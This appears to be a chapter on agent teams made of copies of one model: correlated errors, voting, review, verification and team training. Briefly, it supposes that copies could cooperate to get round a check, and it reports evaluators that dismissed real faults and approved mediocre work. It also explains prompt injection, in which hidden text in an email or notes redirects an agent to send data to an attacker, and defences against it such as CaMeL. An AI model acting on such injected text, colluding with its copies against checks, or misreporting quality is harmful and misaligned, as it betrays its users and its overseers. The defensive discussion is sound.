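The same derivation applies to copies of a model if *θ(x)* is the probability that a fresh run gets question *x* wrong. Suppose 90% of the questions are easy and the model errs in 2% of runs on those and 82% of runs on the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 10%. Two copies both err 6.8% of the time, so *r* is 0.64, even though neither run influences the other. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and *r* is 1.

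This example also shows how a vote can fail to help. If the wrong votes all go to the same answer, a vote over very many runs gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so it still errs 10% of the time. If the model erred in only 40% of runs on the hard questions, the same vote would get every question right. Voting worked for MAKER because its model was usually right about each move of the puzzle.

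Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting lowers the average failure rate, or leaves it unchanged, if no input causes more than half of the programmers' versions to fail. Even then, the gain can be much smaller than it would be if versions failed independently. In one of their examples, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the developer wants fewer than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if their failures were independent, but the developer needs seventeen because some inputs are harder than others.

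### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI systems in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the first 200 tests. Over a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

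Voting still helped considerably. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the groups would have averaged less than one failure each.

Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are ambiguous or especially hard. This matters for agent teams, whose members often work from the same document. If the tennis club's planner writes "juniors may book until six" without saying whether the session has to end by six, five coders may all guess wrong, even if they run on different models.

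In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They then compared groups of programs from different models with groups from a single model. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from the same model, that figure was below 30%.

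### How far different models agree in error

Most language models learn from similar text, so they can make the same mistakes, and copies of one model could be an extreme case of this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. They used published answers from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives similar figures for a smaller and more recent set of models.

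| Pairs of models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| *A Jury*, same pre-training lineage | 42.0% | 31.7% |
| *A Jury*, different lineage | 43.9% | 32.3% |

Chance is probably too low a baseline for judging how often copies of one model make the same mistake, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Careless readers working independently would also pick the tempting ones more often.

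On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same basic architecture did so 7.6 points more often. On Helm, the increase for models from the same company was only 2.2 points. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* shows no advantage for models with different origins, though it compared only 36 pairs. Using a second model from a different company therefore does not guarantee much independence.

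Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed in error more often, even when they had different makers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure called CAPA. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are usually right. CAPA removes this effect:

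*κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

A *κ* of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. In this example, with four possible answers, independent models would be expected to agree on about 81.3% of questions, so if the two models agree on 91%, *κ* is 0.52. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

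Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity (*κ*) rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the rise does not seem to be mainly because good models have only the hardest questions left to get wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute, because two good models may agree on an answer that is correct but marked wrong.

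If the trend has continued, the blind spots of today's strongest models are more alike than those of the models in these two studies. Agreement in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* was only 10 to 12 points above chance, compared with almost 30 in the 2025 study, but the questions and models were different, so these figures don't show whether the trend has continued.

### Thirty copies, one estimate

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, compared copies of one model with different models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The study measured each answer's error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100,000 has an error of −2.

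The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. By the formula for votes, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates. In practice, averaging the estimates of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If each copy had been as likely to guess too high as too low on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

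The copies did not influence one another, and their errors on any given question were independent, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory assumes. But each model was wrong by a similar amount every time it answered the same question. Averaging a model's answers removes the scatter between runs, which was small, and leaves the shared error. Combining different models still left some error, because all fifteen overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

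These were small or medium-sized models with a limit of 1,024 tokens and no extended reasoning. Longer reasoning might lower the shared error or produce more varied answers. Voting can also work better on other tasks. When the models estimated the number of objects in a container, combining answers from thirty copies reduced one model's error by 22%, because its answers varied more from run to run.

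### Debate among copies

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies see one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds of revision in teams of five, the spread of answers had shrunk by 93%, but the copies' shared error had not changed. The team's error was 2.1% lower than a single agent's, and the process took fifteen times as much computation as generating one answer.

Even this small gain did not require debate. Copies that reread only their own previous answer improved at least as much as those that saw their teammates' answers, and they ended up disagreeing more. An agent team can therefore move from disagreement to near-unanimity without becoming more accurate, so the final agreement would mislead a developer who took it as a sign of confidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič see their result as consistent with a 2025 study in which Choi, Zhu and Li attributed most of the gains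 from debate to the vote over the agents' answers rather than to the discussion.

Discussion can help if it moves the team towards a member who happens to be right. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, work out when this happens. They treat the result of a debate as a weighted average of the agents' initial beliefs, with weights that change from question to question. The team beats its best single member if

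*specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret*

The specialisation gain is how much lower the team's error would be if it followed the best agent on each question instead of the agent that is best overall. Diversity measures how much the agents' beliefs differ after weighting. Averaging different beliefs cancels some of their errors. Routing regret is the error added by giving weight to the wrong agents.

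Copies of one model have no lasting specialities, but random sampling can give one of them a better starting point on a particular question. In tests with five agents on GPT-5.4 Mini, debate sometimes did better than averaging the agents' initial beliefs. In one case, the most confident agent was right and persuaded a majority that had started out wrong. An agent's confidence, especially relative to the others, strongly predicted which agent would have the most influence.

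This works only if the more confident copies are more likely to be right. If a model is confidently wrong about the rules on daylight saving, most copies will share both the mistake and the confidence, and the occasional copy that doubts the answer will have very little influence on the debate. The two studies are compatible because one copy in five may start with the right answer on a multiple-choice question, whereas all five copies were usually wrong in the same direction on the Fermi problems.

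### When a better model beats a more varied team

Different models have less correlated errors than copies of one model do, so a mixed team does better if its models are about equally good. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the mixed team's error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams that were each made of copies of one of the five.

The advantage disappears quickly if one model is clearly better. Suppose the better model has a typical error of 1 and the other has a typical error of *k*, with neither biased overall. With a correlation of 0.6 between the models, the average of one answer from each has a variance of

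*(1 + k² + 1.2k) / 4*

If two answers from the better model each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average has a variance of (1 + 1 + 1.8) / 4 = 0.95. Averaging one answer from each model is better only if the second model's typical error is less than about 18% larger than the better model's. If the two models' errors were uncorrelated, it could be up to about 67% larger.

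Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 combinations of two to five models, and none did significantly better than copies of the most accurate model. Among the five-model combinations, the members' average accuracy predicted the team's error almost perfectly, and the correlation between their errors had almost no predictive value.

The same happened with questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The vote missed many of these answers because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and often outnumbered those that were right.

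A developer with one clearly superior model will usually get better results by sampling it repeatedly than by adding weaker models. A mixed team makes more sense when several models are about equally good, or when a test can pick out the one correct answer. Unlike a vote, running the code can often do this.

### Whether instructions can make copies differ

Only weak evidence suggests that giving copies of one model different roles leads them to make different mistakes, which would reduce correlated errors without a second model. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, the gain from voting depended much more on the choice of models than on prompt style or programming language. Bause and colleagues gave their agents roles such as doctor, mathematician and careless student, and found that prompts had only a mild effect on how much the agents' beliefs differed.

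Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a team a different method for breaking down the estimate. This lowered the error by 4.6%, but the result was no longer significant after they corrected for testing several interventions at once, and the team already used five different models. More variation among copies helps a team only if it changes the mistakes they share. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the copies' answers vary about four times as much but changed the team's error by roughly 1% at most.

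Giving copies different methods is still a more promising way to vary them than giving them different job titles. Two coders who both guess how the club's payment service handles refunds will probably make the same guess. If one reads the documentation and the other tries a test payment, they have different evidence and can make different mistakes.

### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices when there is no right answer. Anthropic reported several cases in August 2026. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents on the same model all started building a game together at once, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents could each build anything impressive,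 over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself.

Copies of one model can do harm by choosing the same strategy. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and often different models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

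Copies given different contexts can still agree on a wrong answer. Anthropic tested groups of four agents, dividing the decisive facts among them. The test was a two-option version of the one that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's five copies of Llama failed. Each group held a discussion and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

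A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The groups failed because agents did not mention what only they knew, or gave in when the others seemed to agree. Human groups make the same mistakes. A developer can avoid much of the problem by having the agents report facts, rather than opinions, to one agent that decides.

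## What a separate reviewer or a restricted role adds

The tennis club's tester runs the same model as the coder, so it probably misses some of the same mistakes. It can still be useful if it sees different text, follows different instructions or runs tests the coder did not. Even if a separate agent finds no mistakes, it can make a team safer if the surrounding software limits what each agent may read and do.

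### One round of review

Suppose the coder has finished the booking form and hands it over for review.

1. The reviewer receives some of the available material: the club's request, the specification, the code, the coder's reasoning or the results of tests.
2. It returns a verdict, usually to accept or reject, often with a list of faults and suggested repairs.
3. Somebody acts on the verdict. The coder may revise the form, the software may refuse to publish it, or a person may decide.

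If the reviewer misses an error, the form is no worse than before, but if it raises a false alarm, checking it takes time and may lead the coder to break something that worked.

Let *a* be the share of features that work before the review. The reviewer rejects a share *d* of the faulty features, and the coder repairs a share *r* of those. The reviewer also rejects a share *f* of the working features, and the coder breaks a share *b* of those. The share of working features then changes by

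*(1 − a)·d·r − a·f·b*

As the coder improves, a reviewer has to raise fewer false alarms for its review to help. Suppose 80 of 100 features work. The reviewer rejects 12 of the 20 faulty features, and the coder repairs six of them. It also rejects 12 of the 80 that work, and the coder breaks six of those while revising them. The club still has 80 working features, but has paid for a review and 24 revisions. If 95 features work before the review and the rates of rejection, repair and breakage stay the same, the coder repairs one or two features and breaks seven.

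*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured these rates on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each. A reviewer saw the problem and the last part of the solution, and Gemini revised its answer once if the reviewer rejected it. The reviewer was a second copy of Gemini, a mid-sized model from another family (gpt-oss-20b), or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

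| | Copy of Gemini | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers made right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answers made wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answers after review | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

The copy found the most errors but also rejected a third of the correct answers. Gemini kept its answer after 15 of those 18 false alarms and switched to a wrong one after the other three. In one case, the copy misapplied a fact about circles through points of a triangle, and Gemini changed a correct 17 to 7. If Gemini had switched to a wrong answer all 18 times, its score would have fallen to 43. Only nine of the copy's 41 justified rejections led to a correct answer.

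The other model's gain of 12 points is statistically significant, but the copy's gain of six could be chance, as could the difference between the two reviewers (*p* = 0.238). The results also don't show that review was the best use of the tokens, because the copy's review used as many tokens in total as 3.3 unreviewed attempts, and Tanveer did not test a vote among several attempts.

### Four possible sources of benefit

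| What the reviewer adds | Available to a single-model team? | Available to one agent in one conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh context, without the author's reasoning | Yes | No |
| A different instruction | Yes | Yes, though the old instructions stay in the context |
| New evidence from tests or tools | Yes | Yes |
| A different model | No | No |

A lone coder can switch to a reviewer's checklist and run the booking page itself, but it needs a new context to read its code without having already read its reasons for writing it. So using a separate copy as the reviewer is better than having the coder review its own work only if the fresh context helps.

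### Reading the work without the author's reasoning

Sceptics of self-review usually start from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. According to Tanveer's summary, models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback did not improve and often got worse. Those models lacked today's training in long reasoning.

Later work asked whether the models lacked the knowledge to correct themselves or failed to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the text already contains the answer 3. A model that corrects the user but lets its own 3 stand must have known better. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

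*1 − (share of its own errors corrected) / (share of the user's errors corrected)*

If a model corrects 80% of errors when they come from the user but 28% of the same errors when they appear to be its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so a model often doesn't need a second agent to notice its mistake. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer correcting an earlier statement. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models learn from text full of such corrections, so the leading models of late 2026 probably have a smaller blind spot.

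Planted errors also make a fresh context seem more useful than it is. Tsui collected real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as somebody else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This test is closer to the tennis club's situation, because the coder's mistakes are real ones too. The tester's fresh context removes the blind spot, but not the misunderstanding that led to the mistake.

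*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared fresh and old contexts. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions.

| What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reported faults that matched a planted error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
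| The conversation that produced the work | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| The finished work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| The same conversation, for a second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |

The fresh reviewer did significantly better than a second review in the old conversation, but not significantly better than a single review. The first version of the paper also reported an advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that result after finding that one run's records could not be verified. Language also complicates the comparison, because the reviewers in new sessions wrote in English and the others in Korean, while the scoring program compared their reports with descriptions in Korean.

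So the best evidence for a fresh context is rather weak. Giving the new reviewer the original request did not help either, though a reviewer who has never seen the request can't notice that the juniors' rule is missing. A sensible compromise for the tennis club is to give the tester the request and the page, but not the coder's explanations.

### Lenient and harsh instructions

Models tend to rate their own text more highly than comparable text from elsewhere, a bias called self-preference. It is hard to measure because a model's own answer may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how researchers separate bias from justified preference by using tasks with answers they can check. It also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and others that behave similarly, so hiding which model wrote a text would not remove the bias.

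Anthropic saw this in practice in its planner, generator and evaluator system. Agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre, especially in design, where no test can establish whether the work is good. Using a separate evaluator did not fix this by itself. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The developer read the evaluator's records, looked for verdicts a person would dispute, and rewrote its prompt over several rounds. Making a separate evaluator sceptical in this way was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

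A reviewer can be so sceptical that it rejects correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks, and did not let them run the code. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 74.1% when it also had to explain its verdict, and 87.9% when it had to explain and propose a repair. Meanwhile, the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 3.7% to almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less sensitive to the prompt but still rejected 56% to 62% of the correct programs under all three.

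In nearly half of the explanations for these false alarms, the reviewer claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since a short task description leaves a lot unspecified, but a coder that acted on all of them would waste most of its revisions.

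An instruction therefore mostly trades missed errors against false alarms. The right balance depends on what each costs. OpenAI's account of its own code reviewer, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), values a comment at

*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose the club would lose 30 minutes to a real fault, spend 5 minutes checking a comment, and waste another 10 if the comment is a false alarm. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. OpenAI chose to miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that bothers them too often. But it tolerates more false alarms when it uses automatic checks to train models.

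### Copies and other models as verifiers

A reviewer can also improve results without proposing any repairs. The software throws away each answer the reviewer rejects and asks for another until the reviewer accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define the "verifier gain" of this method as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. If the solver is right with probability *a*, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of right answers and *u* of wrong ones, then

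*gain = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·u) − a*

If a solver is right 60% of the time, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy by 22 points. If the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers instead, the gain is only 6 points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing, however often it is run. In tests with up to ten attempts, actual gains closely matched these predictions.

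Across 37 open models and nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using a verifier from another model family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their usual solutions were more like the solver's, and copies of the same model are as alike as a solver and verifier can be. Better solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, so a stronger model is not necessarily better at checking itself.

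Strong models may gain little from a separate reviewer partly because they already check their own work. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing when a copy of the same model checked their solutions again. Newer reasoning models probably gain as little, though the largest model in the study had only 72 billion parameters.

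The benefit of verification also depends on the task, and it helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. Checking a filled-in Sudoku takes much less work than solving one. Checking a fact takes roughly the knowledge needed to supply it, so a copy that has no information about a payment service's refund rules can't verify the coder's guess about them.

Copies were too lenient in Lu and colleagues' experiments, while the copy in Tanveer's was too harsh. The prompts may explain some of this difference. Tanveer's reviewer had to write a critique of the solution, whereas Lu and colleagues' verifiers reasoned about it and then marked it correct or incorrect. In both studies, a copy added little and a different model added more, even though models from different makers also share many errors.

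### An evaluator that uses the product

Unlike any of these reviewers, Anthropic's evaluator opened each application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. It also tested the interfaces and the database behind the page. It graded the result on several criteria and sent the work back if any score fell below the minimum. The agreed list for the level editor in a program for making video games contained 27 things to test.

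Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for the game maker to this team and to a single agent. The single agent's version showed the characters on the screen, but they did not respond to the controls. The team's version was playable, though one wall was too high to jump over. The team cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

This comparison used one request, run once with each system and at very different budgets. The team also had a planner, which expanded the request to 16 features, and its evaluator combined a fresh context, a sceptical prompt and a browser. A related experiment on web page design suggests that the instructions matter by themselves. The pages were already better in the first round, before the evaluator gave any feedback, apparently because the generator had also read the grading criteria.

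Anthropic then moved to Opus 4.6 and removed parts of the system one at a time. The new model could build for over two hours without dividing the work into stages, and the evaluator now checked the work at the end instead of after each stage. On tasks that the model could do reliably by itself, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense. This fits the formula for a round of review, in which a better author leaves less to repair. On harder tasks the evaluator still found serious gaps. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button changed appearance without recording anything.

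Trębacz and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of evidence. They compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could read the whole code base and run programs. The reviewer with more access found more critical faults and also raised fewer false alarms, a combination that a change of instructions rarely produces.

OpenAI's generator and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes the generator writes on its own, and 46% of these comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% for comments on people's work. When given little computation, the reviewer also lost more of its ability to find known faults in the model's code than in human code. One would expect this if a model has trouble seeing its own mistakes. But the generator's code may differ from people's in other ways, and the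 known faults were only those somebody had already confirmed.

### External checks and the errors they leave

An external check is one whose result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If the coder and the tester both wrongly believe that a date library adjusts for daylight saving time, the tester will read the code and approve it. But if the tester runs the page, a booking for April will appear an hour late, whatever the model believes about the library.

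An error the agents share can still affect the tests. If no agent thinks of trying a date after the clocks change, every test passes. If the tester works out the expected time from the same false belief, the test may even reject a correct page. Tests from the club, or from records of real bookings, would be more independent. A test based on the specification also can't show that the specification was right, so if the specification omits the juniors' rule, a page without that rule passes.

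In Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel checks proofs from untrusted sources, such as the thousand model copies that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem (Freer and Subramanian, lecture notes, 2026). The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Xena points out that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily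 assume that it did.

A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The formal proof still establishes its own statement, but it does not show that the steps in the written argument are correct. Similarly, a booking page that passes its tests may work for reasons other than those the coder gives.

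### Limits on what each agent may do

Separation of duties, like that between a club's treasurer and its auditor, guards against error and fraud, so it doesn't depend on the two people having different knowledge. Sarkis advises companies to merge most of their subagents, but still lists separate permissions as one good use of subagents.

The clearest case for AI agents involves prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email that tells the agent to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Models receive the user's instructions and the email in one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably obey the user while ignoring instructions in the email. A second copy of the model that looks for attacks is a poor defence, because the attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising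 new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security.

In 2023, Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a labelled slot, and the privileged model can refer to the slot, for instance to have its content displayed, without reading it.

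This stops a hidden instruction from choosing the agent's actions, but the instruction can still change the data those actions use. Suppose the club's secretary asks the assistant to send the juniors' contact list to the new coach, whose address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then follow its original plan and send the list to the attacker.

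CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap with ordinary software:

1. The privileged model sees only the secretary's request and writes a short program: open the notes, extract the coach's address, fetch the list, send it.
2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. When it reaches the second step, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and receives an address.
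3. The interpreter attaches a tag to the address that records where it came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a tag also records who may read the value.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The address came from the notes and isn't on the club's list of trusted contacts, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the secretary to approve it.

The two models can share the same weights and may be equally easy to fool. One reads the attacker's text but can't send anything, while the other plans the sending without ever reading that text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) specifies that the interpreter, not the model, sets the tags, so persuasive wording in an email can't get it a better tag. One long conversation cannot reproduce this arrangement, because once the notes are in the context they can influence everything the model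 writes afterwards.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a security test for agents with tools, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a modest loss of usefulness, which it predicts will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also shows that larger teams need such limits at every handoff, because an attack hidden in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to the others.

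The protection limits what the agents do with data but doesn't check whether the data is true, so an attacker who changes the time of a match in the notes can still mislead the secretary. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a secretary who has to approve every message may soon approve them without reading them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that even a refusal can leak information about the notes if an attacker can see the contents of the blocked request, but that seeing only which tool the interpreter refused is harmless.

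The tennis club could apply the same principle to its website with something simpler than CaMeL. An ordinary script, rather than an agent, would publish each version, and only after it had passed the club's tests and the tester had approved it. Copies of one model might also cooperate to get around a check, so the script should require the version to pass the tests even if the tester approves it.

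## Specialisation acquired through training or experience

Copies of one model are interchangeable. If the tennis club's developer swapped the copies behind the coder and the tester but kept each role's instructions, context and tools in place, nothing would change. Copies can stop being interchangeable if a developer trains them separately, which changes their weights, or if they do different work and build up different notes, tools and contexts while their weights stay the same. Either way, agents that started out identical could become better at the work they do most, as people do in Becker and Murphy's model.

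### How a team learns from rewards

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small teams by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The paper was earlier titled *Stronger Together*, and its software is called PettingLLMs.

Scoring a team is harder than scoring one agent. If the booking page works, the coder may have done well in spite of a useless tester. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the general problem: the team shares one reward, but each agent should learn from its own influence on the result. Zhao and colleagues add a team reward and a reward for the agent's own job:

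*rᵢ = α·r_team + r_own,ᵢ*

α is set to 1. For a coder and a tester, the team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. The coder's own reward depends mostly on the same share. The tester's own reward depends on whether a known-correct program passes the tester's tests, since a good test should not reject a correct program.

Training then works as follows:

1. One agent, say the tester, reads its instructions, the problem and the work so far, and its model writes four candidate outputs.
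2. The software scores all four and compares each score with their average.
3. The best candidate becomes the tester's actual output, and the next agent continues from there.
4. After a batch of problems, training makes the above-average candidates more likely and the others less likely.

The software compares only candidates that the model wrote from exactly the same text. When Zhao and colleagues instead used the standard method, which mixed outputs from different points in the work, training could lower a team's score. A team on Qwen3 8B fell from 17.6% to 10.3% on CodeContests, a set of programming problems.

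The coder and the tester can share weights or have role-specific weights. With shared weights, one network is trained on both agents' candidates, and the roles differ only in their prompts. With role-specific weights, both agents start from the same network, but each is trained only on its own candidates. PettingLLMs' *Three-Level Agent Specialization* also describes a compromise, in which the original weights stay fixed and each agent gets a small trained add-on, usually less than 1% of the model's size. A team with role-specific weights is a mixed-model team, even though its models began as copies of the same network.

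### Ninety-six per cent together, six per cent swapped

The most striking result comes from Plan-Path, a task in which agents must find a route across a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles. In the team, a tool agent writes a program that computes a route, and a planner reads the program and its output and chooses the final moves. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model:

| Setup | Accuracy |
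|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 5.0% |
| Each of the two agents, trained and tested alone | 11.0% and 14.5% |
| The same two agents, trained alone but tested together | 16.0% |
| Two agents trained together, with role-specific weights | 96.0% |
| The same two agents, with their weights swapped | 6.0% |

Training each agent alone helped little, even when the two then worked as a team, because they had to learn to use each other's work. Zhao and colleagues give an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a robot pushes boxes onto targets. Before training, the planner received a correct path for the box but moved the robot along that path and hit a wall. After training, it moved the robot behind the box first and then pushed the box.

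The swapped result shows that the agents were no longer interchangeable, but not that they needed separate weights. In the main experiment, after the same kind of training, a team with shared weights scored 96% on Plan-Path and a team with role-specific weights scored 97%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from training the agents as a team.

The results do not show that the job needed two agents. The untrained single agent in the main comparison chose its moves directly, without a program to compute the route. The paper does not test one agent that learns to write the program, read its output and choose the moves in a single conversation. Training a team of two also produces about twice as many examples per step on this task as training one agent.

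The rewards on Plan-Path were also unusually helpful, because they showed the planner whether each move lay on a shortest route. But when Zhao and colleagues rewarded only success and correctly formatted output, a Qwen3 8B team with shared weights still scored 89%, compared with 93% with the original rewards.

### Where shared weights did as well

The full comparison of shared and role-specific weights covers nine sets of problems. All scores are percentages.

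| | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, role-specific | 8B, shared | 8B, role-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4×4) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
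| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Role-specific weights helped most consistently with code, where they added an average of 2.4 points on the small model and 1.2 on the larger one. Zhao and colleagues think this is because writing a program and writing tests are very different jobs.

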